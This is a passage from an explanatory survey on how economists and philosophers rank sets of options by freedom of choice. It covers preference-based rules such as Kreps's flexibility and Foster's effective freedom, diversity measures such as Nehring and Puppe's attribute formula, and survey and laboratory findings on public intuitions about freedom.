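She also has to decide how strongly each taste should count. If she multiplies all the nostalgic values by three and keeps the probabilities equal, Return rises to 13.33 and Open only to 12.67. Sadowski points out that existing models of this type cannot separate tastes from beliefs about how likely they are. For example, someone who gives the pioneering taste a probability of 20% and the others 40% each, but would care twice as much about every outcome if she had the pioneering taste, ranks all sets exactly as in the equal-chances case, so an observer who saw only her ranking couldn't tell the two cases apart. Sadowski lets the person's choice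 among sets depend on information she receives, and infers her beliefs from how her choices change.

Kreps's model doesn't determine a single list of future tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtained a unique list by enriching the set of things the person chooses among. They also let her prefer commitment in some circumstances, so that she may want fewer options. The assumption that a larger set is never worse is open to doubt, because people can give in to temptation or find it hard to think through many alternatives. Potoms and Lauwers (2013), in *Ranking opportunity sets, averaging versus preference for freedom*, give rules under which adding a worse option to a good one lowers the value of the set. A society that expected to misuse an option might have a similar reason to close it off, but it would then be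 giving up freedom for something else.

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the same expected value as a measure of freedom in 1995, arguing that the concept of freedom has no practical use unless it yields a complete ranking. Foster shows that both earlier measures are special cases of Arrow's. If one taste is certain, Arrow's measure becomes indirect utility. If every ordering of the outcomes is equally likely, and an option's value is the number of outcomes it equals or beats, Arrow's measure becomes the counting rule.

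### Options a reasonable person could choose

In Kreps's model, a person values flexibility for what she may later get out of it. Other work tries to keep preferences in the measure while treating freedom as valuable in itself. In 1982 Peter Jones and Robert Sugden suggested using reasonable preferences, meaning those a reasonable person might have in the chooser's situation, whatever the chooser actually prefers. On their view, if no reasonable person would care which of two options she got, a choice between them adds little to anyone's freedom. In 1998 Sugden developed the idea further, and Pattanaik and Xu turned it into formal rules.

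One of their rules counts the options in a set that rank first under at least one reasonable preference ordering. No reasonable ordering ranks being beheaded at dawn first, so adding it to the twelve good options leaves the count at twelve. The rule still counts teaching among Jill's options even if she is certain to choose engineering, because a reasonable person might have chosen to teach.

But the rule does not meet Sen's original objection. If reasonable people disagree about which of the bad, awful and dismal options is the least unpleasant, each comes first for someone, and the dreadful set scores 3, the same as the good one. The rule also favours Managed. All six of its societies are worth 1 under every taste, so they tie for first within the set and Managed scores 6, against 3 for Open and 2 for Return. If ties were not allowed, Managed would score between 1 and 3, depending on whether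 the three tastes favour the same coins and holidays.

The problem comes from judging each set by itself. Pattanaik and Xu also studied a rule that doesn't count an option if it would never come first when added to the other set. Under this rule, the dreadful options score zero against the good ones, and Managed scores zero against Open or Return. Open still beats Return by three to two.

In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu rank set A above set B if A contains more of the options that are essential in A and B combined. An option is essential in a set if removing it would leave the person with less freedom. Clemens Puppe introduced this notion in 1996 and required every set to have at least one essential option. If an evaluator uses reasonable preferences, the essential options are those that come first under at least one of them. Today's world, great cities and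 settled planets each come first under one taste in the combined set of Open and Return, and farming regions come first under none. Open has two of these three essential options and Return has one, so Open ranks higher. Both rank above Managed.

This rule can produce rankings that form a cycle. Suppose everyone agrees that a good bicycle is better than any of three poor ones, but reasonable people might otherwise rank the bicycles, a car and a boat in any order. The set of three poor bicycles ranks above the set of the car and the boat, by three to two. The car and the boat rank above the good bicycle, by two to one. But the good bicycle ranks above the three poor ones, by one to zero, because none of them is essential once it is available. Puppe and Xu constructed a case with this structure and showed that their rule avoids cycles only under very restrictive conditions. They take this as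 a reason to use more information than a list of essential options, such as how similar the options are.

### Agreement among all admissible preferences

Foster's effective freedom compares sets of options using a list of admissible preference orderings, any of which the person might turn out to have when she chooses. Set A offers at least as much effective freedom as set B if, under every ordering on the list, the best option in A is at least as good as the best in B. A offers more if its best option is also strictly better under at least one ordering. This comparison requires neither counting options nor using probabilities.

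Weighing options by preferences gives the right ranking in Sen's example. Suppose the orderings agree that each good option is better than each bad one and disagree about everything else. Any set with a good option then ranks above any set without one. If both sets have good options, set A ranks at least as high as set B if it contains all of B's good options, regardless of which bad options either set contains.

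The rule can work even when the orderings disagree about every pair of options. Foster imagines Kamala, who on some nights wants films with many dances and few fights, and on other nights the reverse, so her two moods rank four films in opposite orders. In both moods, a choice between the film with the most dancing and the film with the most fighting is better than a choice between the two films in the middle, because it includes her favourite.

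In the three-policy example, Open and Return rank above Managed in effective freedom, but they cannot be ranked against each other. Return is better under the nostalgic taste, by 10 to 6, and Open is better under the other two. Foster shows that one set has at least as much effective freedom as another exactly when its Arrow value is at least as high for every possible assignment of probabilities. Neither Open nor Return meets this condition, because which has the higher Arrow value depends on whether the probability of the nostalgic taste is above the 56% threshold given earlier. Without any idea of how likely that taste is, an evaluator has no basis for ranking them.

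How many pairs of sets the rule can rank depends on which preference orderings are on the list. With only one ordering, the rule is indirect utility and ranks every pair. It reduces to inclusion when the list has every possible ordering, so it can then rank two sets only if one contains the other.

Foster also offers a way to fill the gaps. For each set, the evaluator counts the outcomes, available or not, that are no better than the set's best option under every admissible taste. The count is eight of the ten outcomes for Return, nine for Open and six for Managed, so Open comes first. But this brings back the counting rule's weakness. If someone divides today's world into three versions that differ only in their coins, Return's count rises to ten of twelve while Open's stays at nine, which puts Return first.

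All of this assumes that people learn their tastes before they choose from the set. In lectures published in 2002, Sen proposed a stricter test for a person who must choose before learning their tastes, which requires some single option in A to be at least as good as every option in B under every admissible ordering. Return and Open both pass this test against Managed. But Open's flexibility benefits later generations only if they make the choice themselves. If today's generation had to settle the long-run outcome, much of Open's advantage would disappear. A cautious chooser who compared outcomes only by their worst possible value would pick farming regions under Return and either farming regions or great cities under Open, all of which have a worst value of 4.

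### Who decides which preferences are reasonable?

An evaluator might try to avoid the question by using people's actual preferences. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, illustrates the usual objection with Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. By his new preferences, farming is the best option in both his old and new sets of options, so indirect utility implies that the ban did not reduce his freedom. Most political philosophers would deny that a person can regain his freedom just by ceasing to want what he has lost.

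The same problem affects the three policies on a larger scale. Suppose the administration in Managed raises its citizens to value managed societies at 10 and everything else at 1. If an evaluator judges Managed by the taste it produces and Open by the original three tastes, Managed scores 10 and Open scores 8.67. Like Bob's government, the administration could raise its score by changing what people want.

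Costella divides definitions of reasonable preferences into substantive and procedural ones. A substantive definition may use an objective standard of reasonableness, preferences the person might have in future, those of her social group, or those of a large enough share of society. Each has critics, and none is generally accepted. The procedural definition, from the philosopher Constanze Binder, starts from the person's own deeper values or identities. Her reasonable preferences are all the complete orderings that rank one option at least as high as another whenever all of those values or identities do. Costella objects that people may not know how the options rank under each of their values, and that outsiders would find this hard to discover.

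She thinks actual preferences can still be used to weigh options, if the evaluator uses them to judge what an option contributes to self-expression. People express what they care about partly by turning down alternatives. When Bob could have become a doctor, he expressed something about himself by choosing to farm, which he can't do when farming is the only job open to him. The ban therefore deprives him of a way to express himself, even if he now prefers farming.

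This is a good reply for Bob, but it doesn't help with people not yet born, who matter most in the choice between Return, Open and Managed. They have no actual preferences to consult and no deeper values from which to derive reasonable ones, and the policy will influence what they come to want. Somebody alive today therefore has to apply the substantive definitions, which are the controversial ones.

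The evaluator can at least judge all three policies against the same list of tastes, so that no policy improves its own score by changing people's tastes. The list can include the taste that Managed would produce. If she adds it to the other three and gives all four equal probability, Open is worth 6.75, Return 5.25 and Managed 3.25. Managed overtakes Open only if the new taste has a probability above 46%. Effective freedom is much more sensitive to added tastes, because a single admissible taste that favours managed societies, however unlikely, leaves all three policies unranked.

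Making the list of possible preferences as broad as possible protects unborn people from present prejudices, but every added taste can remove comparisons, until one set can be ranked above another only if it contains all of the other's options. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, commenting on Puppe's work, agree with him that ranking sets under many possible preferences is like combining many people's preferences into one social ranking. Ryan notes that impossibility results are common here for the same reason. An evaluator who wants a complete ranking has to decide how to trade one possible person's tastes off against another's, much as a government does with actual citizens.

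Another reply is to ask her only whether each option is at least as good as the status quo or worse. Puppe and Xu describe someone who can make this judgment but cannot rank the options. This amounts to admitting every ordering that puts the options at least as good as the status quo above those that are worse. If she judges that farming regions, great cities and settled planets are all at least as good as today's world, and that the managed societies are worse, effective freedom puts Open and Return above Managed. She need not guess how future people will rank cities against planets, but she must rule out that they could reasonably prefer a managed society, and defenders of Managed would dispute that.

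A last possibility is not to list tastes in advance. In Kreps's theorem, the tastes are derived from the person's own ranking of sets of options, and Kreps later reinterpreted his model to cover contingencies she cannot foresee. Nehring (1999) likewise traces the preference for flexibility to implicit uncertainty about future preferences, which reflects an expectation that something unforeseen will happen. This approach suits a society facing great change, since nobody in 1700 could have listed the tastes of people today. But someone alive now still makes the ranking, and it includes her guesses about later generations whether or not she can state them.

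In the example, ranking Managed last is therefore much easier to defend than ranking Open above Return. To put Managed last, an evaluator only has to judge that its societies are worse than the alternatives, or that few people would come to prefer them. To put Open above Return, she needs to know how likely future people are to want today's world back and how much it would matter to them, and no definition of reasonable preferences gives either number.

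## Counting different kinds of option: measures of diversity

Suppose a commuter can take the train or a red car. Offering her a blue car as well adds little to her freedom, but it raises her number of options from two to three, just as offering her a helicopter would. An evaluator who knows that few people care about the colour of a car can use preferences to explain why the blue car adds less freedom than the helicopter. A diversity measure doesn't require this knowledge. It scores a set of options by how much they differ from one another, so a blue car adds little to a set that already includes a red one.

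This could help with the three policies, because people who disagree about whether great cities would be better than farming regions can still agree that the two are very different.

### Grouping similar options

Pattanaik and Xu proposed a simple measure of this kind in *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000). The evaluator decides which pairs of options are similar, then sorts the set into the fewest possible groups so that all the options within a group are similar to each other. The number of groups measures the freedom of choice. The sets {train, red car} and {train, red car, blue car} both need two groups, so adding the blue car does not increase the measure. Adding the helicopter would, because it needs a third group.

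The evaluator can sometimes sort the same set in several ways, because two options can each be similar to a third without being similar to each other. Suppose two room temperatures are similar if they are no more than two degrees apart. Then 18 degrees is similar to 20, and 20 to 22, but 18 is not similar to 22. The evaluator can group 20 with 18 or with 22, but not with both, so the three temperatures form two groups either way.

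Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, derived this rule from axioms, as others had done for the counting rule. One is the familiar condition that all one-option sets offer equal freedom. The other two, one on enlarging sets and one on combining them, are adapted to take account of similarity between options.

If the six managed societies are similar to one another and no other outcomes are similar, Open scores 3, Return 2 and Managed 1. Splitting great cities into railway cities and canal cities leaves Open at 3, as long as the evaluator judges the two kinds similar. She no longer has to decide how finely to divide the options, but she has to decide which ones are similar, and this can affect the scores just as much. For example, someone who thought today's world similar to a world of self-governing farming regions, because it already has many farms, would give Return a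 score of 1, the same as Managed.

The rule also treats options as either similar or not, with no degrees of similarity. Van Hees objects that a choice between a blue train and a red bus then offers as much freedom as a choice between a blue train and a glass of red wine. If no two options are similar, the rule gives the same result as the counting rule.

### The range of a set

An evaluator who can place options on a scale has more information about them. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, represents each option as a point in a space whose dimensions are measurable characteristics, such as the speed and price of a vehicle. The convex hull of a set is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all its points. For two points it is the line between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. A new option adds freedom if and only if it lies outside the hull of the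 existing options.

Sliding or reflecting the whole set doesn't affect the ranking, so only the set's shape and extent matter. The ranking is a generalised form of inclusion between hulls, so it can leave two sets unranked if their hulls have different shapes.

Van Hees tests the range rule on freedom of speech. Suppose political opinions lie on a scale from left to right. If a government allows only the two extreme opinions, the range is as wide as if it allowed every opinion, so the rule implies that citizens have the same freedom of speech in both cases. Van Hees finds this odd, but Klemisch-Ahlert accepts it. She thinks this freedom depends mainly on the permitted extremes, and that also allowing moderate opinions does not increase it. Van Hees adds that many Western countries allow all opinions except extreme right-wing ones. By the range rule, their citizens have less freedom of speech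 than people who may express only the two extremes.

Klemisch-Ahlert ignores options that lie between others partly because people often choose repeatedly from the same set. A worker who decides each month whether to live in the city or the country can divide her time between them in almost any proportion, so the option of a half-urban life adds little to her freedom. But a society that settles its long-run future only once can't average its choices in this way.

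Suppose an evaluator places the outcomes of the three policies on a scale of technological development, with farming regions at 0, today's world at 1, great cities at 2 and settled planets at 3. Open then has a range of 3 and Return a range of 1. If the managed societies all use the same technology, Managed has a range of 0. This order looks right, but great cities lie between farming regions and settled planets, so the rule implies that people would lose no freedom if they could no longer build great cities. The results also depend on which dimensions the evaluator chooses. If the evaluator adds coin design and the date of the holiday, the managed societies spread out in new directions, and their hull may no longer fit inside Open's.

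### Distance from a possible ideal

On the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's measure, expected compromise, options in between do add to a person's freedom. The measure is the average distance from each ideal she might have to the nearest option available to her. A smaller average means more freedom.

In his example, the options are temperatures, and a person's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30 degrees. If she can choose only 0 or 30, her nearest option is 10 degrees away when her ideal is 10, and 15 degrees away when it is 15. The average distance over all possible ideals is 7.5 degrees. If she can also choose 15, she is never more than 7.5 degrees from her ideal, and the average falls to 3.75. Applying the same calculation to some other sets shows how the measure differs from the range rule.

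| Available temperatures | Range | Expected compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 30 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 0, 15, 30 | 30 | 3.75 |
| 0, 15, 16, 30 | 30 | 3.52 |
| 7.5, 22.5 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 15 | 0 | 7.5 |

Near-duplicates barely affect this measure, since adding 16 degrees to a set that already has 15 improves the average by less than a quarter of a degree. The last row is harder to accept, because a person whose only option is 15 degrees has no choice, yet she scores the same as someone who can choose between 0 and 30. Expected compromise also conflicts with the axiom that all one-option sets tie, because having only 0 degrees would score 15, which is worse than the score for having only 15 degrees. It measures how well a set suits someone whose ideal is unknown, which is not quite the same as how much choice she has.

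The measure has the same form as Kreps's formula for uncertain tastes. Each possible ideal corresponds to a taste, under which options further from the ideal are worth less. The evaluator uses distances instead of information about preferences, but she still has to say how likely each ideal is.

An even spread of ideals has an obvious meaning for temperatures but not for societies. Suppose outcomes of different kinds are a distance of 1 apart, and the distances between managed societies are negligible. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the ideal, Managed has the smallest expected compromise, at 0.4, followed by Open at 0.7 and Return at 0.8. If each of the five kinds of future is equally likely, Open comes first at 0.4, followed by Return at 0.6 and Managed at 0.8. The ranking therefore still depends on how finely the options are divided, because that affects the probabilities.

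### Van Hees's impossibility results

Van Hees tried to repair Pattanaik and Xu's independence axiom instead, by making the effect of adding an option to two sets depend on distance:

- If A and B offer equal freedom, adding x to both puts A ahead when x is farther from A than from B, and leaves them tied when the distances are equal.
- If A already offers more freedom and x is at least as far from A as from B, A stays ahead.

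To use this condition, an evaluator needs a measure of how far an option is from a whole set. The most familiar measure is the distance to the set's nearest member, but van Hees proved that the revised condition then contradicts the axiom that all one-option sets tie. The proof needs only four equally spaced options, such as holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks. In the steps below, {1, 3} means a choice between a one-week and a three-week holiday.

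1. {1} and {4} tie, because neither offers a choice.
2. Add three weeks to both. This is two weeks away from {1} but only one week away from {4}, so {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}.
3. Add two weeks to both. The nearest member is one week away in each case, so {1, 2, 3} offers more freedom than {2, 3, 4}.
4. Start again from {1} and {4}, but add two weeks first. Now {2, 4} offers more freedom than {1, 2}. Adding three weeks to both gives the result that {2, 3, 4} offers more freedom than {1, 2, 3}, which contradicts step 3.

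The contradiction arises even if the ranking is neither complete nor transitive. A similar contradiction arises if the evaluator uses the distance from the farthest member. A weighted average of the nearest and farthest distances also fails, although van Hees needs a slightly stronger condition and five equally spaced options to show it. He explains that all these methods use an option's distance from only one or two members of the set.

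An evaluator can avoid these contradictions by using the distances from all the members. For example, she could rank sets by the sum of the distances between their options. However, this ranking gives too much credit to near-duplicates. Suppose a person can choose between 0 and 30 degrees. Adding 15 degrees increases the sum by 15 + 15 = 30, while adding 31 degrees increases it by 31 + 1 = 32. Under this ranking, 31 degrees therefore adds more freedom than 15 degrees, even though it is nearly the same as 30.

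To prevent this, van Hees required that an option almost identical to an existing one never add more freedom than an option far from all the existing ones. But this conflicts with the idea that the more distant of two options adds more freedom to a set. The conflict arises if an option's distance from a set is the sum of its distances from the members, as in the temperature example, or the average of those distances. Van Hees found that combining the sum with the distance to the nearest member doesn't remove the conflict.

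At least one of these requirements therefore has to be dropped or weakened. Van Hees points to work by Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, who kept the nearest distance but weakened the independence condition further. Their ranking is equivalent to a measure the economist Martin Weitzman proposed in 1992.

Weitzman began with the idea that each new option increases a set's diversity by its distance from the nearest option already there. The total can depend on the order of the additions. Starting with 0 degrees, adding 15 and then 30 gives 15 + 15 = 30, while adding 30 and then 15 gives 30 + 15 = 45. The total is the same in every order only if, among any three options, the two largest distances are equal, as they are in an evolutionary tree. Weitzman also devised a more general formula, but Nehring and Puppe object in *Diversity* that under this formula an option can add more to a large set than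 to a smaller set inside it.

### Adding up attributes

Instead of starting with distances, Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start with what the options are like. They developed their theory for sets of species, but it applies equally to sets of options. The evaluator lists the relevant attributes, gives each a weight, and adds up the weights of those that at least one option has. In symbols,

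v(S) = Σ λ(f), summed over every attribute f that some option in S has,

where λ(f) is the weight of attribute f and is never negative.

Each attribute counts only once, however many options share it. Suppose being a train and being a car each have a weight of 1, and each colour of car has a weight of 0.05. Then the set {train, red car} is worth 2.05. Adding a blue car raises this to 2.10, because only its colour is new. The set {red car, blue car} is worth only 1.10.

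The formula also avoids the contradiction about holidays. Suppose six attributes matter, each with a weight of 1: lasting at least two, at least three or at least four weeks, and lasting at most one, at most two or at most three weeks. Each holiday has exactly three of these, so all one-option sets tie. {1, 3} is worth 5 and {3, 4} is worth 4. The two-week holiday adds no new attribute to {1, 3}, but it adds "at most two weeks" to {3, 4}. Both sets are then worth 5, and the result is the same if the evaluator adds the holidays in the other order. The evaluator has given up the assumption that an option's distance from a set depends only on its distance from the nearest or the farthest member.

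With these attributes, a two-week holiday adds nothing to a choice between one week and four, just as under the range rule. If the evaluator thinks a moderate option adds freedom, she has to give weight to an attribute that neither extreme has, such as being moderate.

Pairwise distances can also miss a difference between two sets that attributes reveal. Nehring and Puppe give an abstract example, which becomes easier to follow with societies that may or may not have a monarchy, a state church, an army and a written constitution. Two sets each contain four societies:

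- First set: one society with none of these features, one with an army and a constitution, one with a monarchy and an army, and one with a church and an army.
- Second set: the same first three societies, and one with a monarchy and a constitution.

In both sets, any two societies differ in exactly two features, so the distances are identical. But the first set lets people choose either way on every feature, while no society in the second has a state church. Nehring and Puppe show that pairwise distances are enough to measure diversity only when the attributes form certain simple patterns, such as the nested groups in biological classification.

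In the three-policy example, suppose each kind of society has a weight of 1, and the details that distinguish each managed society have a weight of 0.05. Open is then worth 3, Return 2 and Managed 1 + 6 × 0.05 = 1.3. If the evaluator also gives each outcome under Open and Return 0.05 for its own details, Open rises to 3.15 and Return to 2.1, and the order stays the same.

A long enough list of minor details can still change the ranking. If Managed offered 400 societies, combining 20 holiday dates with 20 coin designs, and each society counted for 0.05, Managed would be worth 1 + 400 × 0.05 = 21. If the evaluator instead gave 0.05 to each date and each coin design, it would be worth 1 + 40 × 0.05 = 3, the same as Open. Counting attributes separately limits the effect of near-duplicates, but she still has to decide how finely to divide the attributes.

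Unlike the counting rule, the formula can also account for uncertainty about which options are available. The evaluator multiplies each attribute's weight by the probability that at least one available option has it. If there is only a 10% chance that people could ever settle other planets, Open's value falls from 3 to 2.1, barely more than Return's.

Nehring and Puppe apply this to a conservation authority that can save either a rhinoceros whose relatives are all endangered or a species with many distant relatives in no immediate danger. Saving the second species may add more diversity at first, but saving the rhinoceros becomes more valuable over time as its relatives risk dying out. The choice depends partly on how much weight the authority gives to the future. Similarly, a society has more reason to protect an option if its closest substitutes may disappear too.

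Some diversity indices are unsuitable for measuring freedom of choice. Nehring and Puppe distinguish the richness of a set from how evenly its members are spread across types. Ecologists often measure this evenness, and one index that does so is 1 / Σp², where p is the share of each type. A choice between one train and one car scores 2, but adding 98 more cars lowers the score to 1.02, even though both original options remain.

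### Judging similarity without values

The attribute formula gives great cities twenty times as much weight as the details of a managed society. An evaluator has to justify this ratio, and it is not clear that she can without judging what matters in life.

Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2003), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, treat measuring diversity as a descriptive task, without assuming any particular ethical position. This approach suits some cases well. A thermometer shows how far apart two temperatures are, and biologists can estimate how long ago two species last shared a common ancestor without saying whether either is worth saving. If similarity between societies were a fact of this kind, people with opposed ideals could use the same measure.

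Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, gives the opposite answer. To apply Nehring and Puppe's formula to freedom, an evaluator must judge how much it matters to a person's freedom that she can bring about an outcome with a particular attribute. In Sher's example of transport, the attributes might be speed, comfort and low cost. The evaluator has to choose these over the countless other ways a train differs from a car, and then weigh them against one another.

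Sher is right about the choice of attributes, even if distances along a chosen dimension are factual. Even the date of a holiday can matter, because it may decide whether a religious minority can keep its holy day. If such details had a weight of more than 1/3 for each managed society, and Open's outcomes got no credit for their own details, Managed would rank above Open. If all outcomes got the same credit for their details, the weight would have to exceed 2/3. A secular evaluator and a devout one could therefore agree on every fact about the two policies and still rank them differently.

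However, these value judgements are less demanding than a ranking of the outcomes. An evaluator can regard the choice between city life and farming as important without saying which is better. This is useful when the people concerned are not yet born, because she doesn't have to predict which they will prefer.

Sher notes that the formula is nevertheless mathematically equivalent to Kreps's. To see one direction, suppose that for each attribute there is a person who cares only about getting it. She values a set at the attribute's weight if any option has it, and at zero otherwise. Adding up these values gives Nehring and Puppe's total. Kreps's formula requires the evaluator to know what tastes people may have, whereas Nehring and Puppe's requires knowing which possibilities matter to people's freedom.

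Sher uses this equivalence to combine the instrumental and intrinsic value of choice, and shows that under certain conditions a measure that responds to both must be a weighted average of them. If the nostalgic, urban and pioneering tastes are equally likely, Open ranks first for both flexibility and diversity, so it ranks first whatever the weights. If most people will probably be nostalgic, Return ranks first for flexibility, and the overall order depends on the weight given to diversity.

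Diversity alone does not answer Sen's objection about dreadful options. Being beheaded at dawn is very different from twelve pleasant ways of spending the day, so a measure that rewards difference may give it more credit than a thirteenth pleasant option. A policy that left people to choose between famine, slavery and endless war would score 3 under the similarity rule, the same as Open. For a weighted version of the counting rule, Klemisch-Ahlert suggests that an evaluator could give less weight to options that violate human rights. Cote instead argues that the quality of options affects how valuable a person's freedom is, but not how much of it she has. On that view, the three terrible futures could offer as much freedom as Open, but that freedom would be far less valuable.

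People might also decide for themselves how much different kinds of option matter. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) proposes a framework that takes account of individuals' preferences over the diversity of their options. This would let a devout citizen give more weight to the date of a holiday than a secular citizen does. Like Costella's proposal, though, it doesn't help with people not yet born.

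## What people in ten countries count as freedom

Arguments about these measures rely heavily on intuitions about examples, such as whether a blue car adds much to a choice that already includes a red one. Most of these intuitions come from economists and philosophers. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of the public's intuitions, conducted in March 2021 with 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each country's sample was representative in age and gender.

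### Two patients and their hospitals

Participants read about two identical men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who each need a low-risk operation and four days of recovery in hospital. Their insurance plans offer different lists of hospitals. The surgery is equally good everywhere, but an independent agency has rated each hospital out of 100 for its staff other than doctors and for its comfort. In one comparison, Mr Green can use only a hospital rated 80 for staff and 75 for comfort, written (80, 75). Mr Yellow can use that hospital or another rated (71, 89).

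Each participant saw 15 comparisons, with at most three hospitals in a plan. For each comparison, they said which man has more freedom of choice, which hospital is best, and which man has the better plan, all things considered. They could also call the men equal or name several hospitals as joint best. The table gives the answers for seven of the comparisons, leaving out the people who saw no difference.

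| Shorter list | Longer list | Longer list freer | Shorter list freer | Longer list the better plan | Shorter list the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | The same, plus a different one | 79% | 6% | 60% | 8% |
| Two similar hospitals | The same, plus a third like them | 73% | 6% | 52% | 8% |
| Two similar hospitals | The same, plus a clearly different one | 75% | 7% | 60% | 10% |
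| Two good hospitals | The same, plus a slightly worse one | 67% | 9% | 41% | 15% |
| Two good hospitals | The same, plus a bad one (60, 60) | 64% | 10% | 36% | 19% |
| Two good hospitals | The same, plus a very bad one (20, 30) | 55% | 15% | 25% | 28% |
| One excellent hospital | Three much worse ones | 69% | 24% | 16% | 73% |

Most people thought that adding even a very bad hospital to a patient's plan made him freer, but few thought it made the plan better. The public was less inclined than Sen to deny that a bad option adds freedom, but his example, being beheaded at dawn, is a far worse option than a bad hospital.

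### Matching answers to rules

Ferreira and colleagues worked out how a person would answer all 15 comparisons under each of 23 rules. These included the counting rule, indirect utility, effective freedom, several combinations of number and quality, and some contrary rules, such as preferring the smaller of two menus when the best options tie.

The researchers assumed that each participant follows one rule but answers at random in some fraction ε of the comparisons. With three possible answers, a random answer still agrees with the rule a third of the time, so an answer departs from the rule with probability 2ε/3. For each rule, they found the ε that made the participant's answers most probable. For example, if someone's answers agree with the counting rule in 14 of the 15 comparisons, the best ε for that rule is 0.1. They then assigned each participant to the rule that gave their answers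 the highest probability. They did this separately for the questions about freedom and about the better plan.

In their judgments about freedom, 68% of participants fitted a rule in the counting family. The plain counting rule fitted 38%, and rules that compare the number of options first and use quality only to break ties fitted another 20%. A weaker rule, on which an extra option never reduces freedom, fitted 8%. This leaves about 2% for the family's remaining rule, which counts dissimilar options. Rules based on the best option fitted 11% of participants, and rules based on reasonable preferences fitted 3%.

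Participants answered quite differently when asked which plan was better. The counting family fitted only 16% of them, the best-option family 37%, and reasonable preferences 16%. No single rule fitted more than 14%. The fit was also looser than for freedom, with an average ε of 0.30 compared with 0.21, although purely random answers would have given 0.70.

After adjusting for differences between the samples, Ferreira and colleagues found that the counting family's share of the freedom answers ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal. Participants don't seem to have counted in order to finish quickly, since the fastest quarter were less likely to count. The order of the questions had some effect, as the plain counting rule fitted 42% of those who answered the freedom question first and 34% of those who first had to name the best hospital.

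### The axioms and the near-duplicates

Some of the comparisons also bear on Pattanaik and Xu's three axioms. Strict monotonicity had strong support, with 79% saying that two hospitals offered more freedom than one of them alone. Indifference between one-option sets, the axiom that Foster blames for the counting rule, had less support. When each man had a single hospital and neither hospital was better on both ratings, 65% said the men were equally free. When one hospital was clearly better, this fell to between 55% and 57%, and at least 40% thought the man with the better hospital was freer.

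Independence, the axiom that Pattanaik and Xu doubted, fit people's answers better. One comparison offered (80, 80) to one man and (70, 90) to the other. Another added the same hospital, (80, 75), to both lists. The first man's two hospitals then differed only by five points for comfort, while the second man's differed much more. Anyone who ranks {train, red car} above {blue car, red car} should say that the second man is now freer. Only 16% said so, while 22% chose the first man and 63% said they were equally free, almost the same share as before the addition. These are totals, so they don't show that each person was consistent.

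Participants were almost as likely to say that a third hospital increased freedom when it was much like the first two (73%) as when it was clearly different (75%). This is evidence against the idea that diversity measures capture the ordinary meaning of freedom. But two hospitals with similar ratings are still separate places, perhaps in different towns, so participants may not have seen them as duplicates. People might be less likely to say that a second version of a managed society adds freedom if it differs from the first only in its coins.

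### Valuing freedom for itself

Economists usually rely on indirect utility, which treats freedom only as a means. To test whether the public agrees, Ferreira and colleagues looked for participants who thought one plan offered more freedom, although its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. If these participants still called the freer plan better overall, the researchers counted them as valuing freedom for its own sake.

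The average participant met about seven such cases and favoured the freer plan in 48% of them. Among those who met at least one, 85% favoured the freer plan at least once and 58% at least three times. About four in five participants met a case where the freer plan's best hospital was worse than the other plan's, and 34% of them favoured the freer plan in at least one such case.

Careless answers could produce some of these results. Suppose a person cares only about the best hospital but answers the question about the better plan at random 30% of the time, the average error rate for that question. In each case she has a 10% chance of picking the freer plan by accident. Over seven cases, she has a 52% chance of picking it at least once but only a 3% chance of picking it at least three times. The 58% figure is therefore much stronger evidence than the 85%. The 34% figure is weaker, because she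 would have a 19% chance of picking the freer plan at least once in two cases. Ferreira and colleagues argue that errors hide the attitude more often than they create it.

Flexibility doesn't explain the pattern. In eight of the comparisons, the ratings made it easy to tell which hospitals the men would prefer, so they didn't need extra options to guard against uncertainty about their tastes. Participants still favoured the freer plan in 40% of the relevant cases. Distance is an unlikely reason to value a hospital rated (20, 30), though participants may have assumed that a longer list would include one closer to home.

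Participants decided for themselves which plan was freer, so valuing freedom in this sense isn't quite the same as valuing a longer list. In the comparison with the very bad hospital, about 1,660 people met the test for valuing freedom for itself, but only about 1,200 of all participants called the longer list the better plan. So at least 450 of the 1,660 thought the shorter list was both freer and better. Perhaps they believed that a dreadful option takes freedom away, or they chose the plan they liked in answer to both questions.

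### Paying less for a menu than for its best item

Two members of the same team had earlier found an aversion to choice in the laboratory. *On Attitudes to Choice* (Le Lec and Tarroux, 2020) reported that people valued a menu significantly less than its best item. A preprint of the study, included in *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (Le Lec, 2019), describes an experiment in Rennes with 72 participants, nearly all of them students.

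The participants put a price on every menu of one or more of four websites, those of three television channels and the newspaper *Le Monde*. A computer picked one menu and a random price. If the price was below a participant's valuation of that menu, she chose one website from it and could use only that site for the next half hour. If the price was above her valuation, she received the money instead and spent the half hour in front of a blank screen. This gave her a reason to state her valuations honestly.

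On average, participants valued a menu at €2.20, about 45 cents less than they valued its best website on its own. Two other ways of estimating the best website's value gave smaller gaps, of 26 and 33 cents. Adding a less attractive website to a menu lowered the menu's value by about 10 cents. About half of the participants were averse to choice, between 25% and 30% liked it, and the rest were roughly neutral.

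Part of the gap could be a statistical artefact. If valuations contain random errors, the item with the highest valuation will tend to be overvalued. Le Lec and Tarroux controlled for this noise in regressions, and larger menus still had lower values.

The researchers consider it plausible that people fear choosing badly when the time comes, or that they estimate a menu's value by roughly averaging the values of its items. Both explanations fit the finding that a menu's value usually lay between the value of its best item and the average value of all its items.

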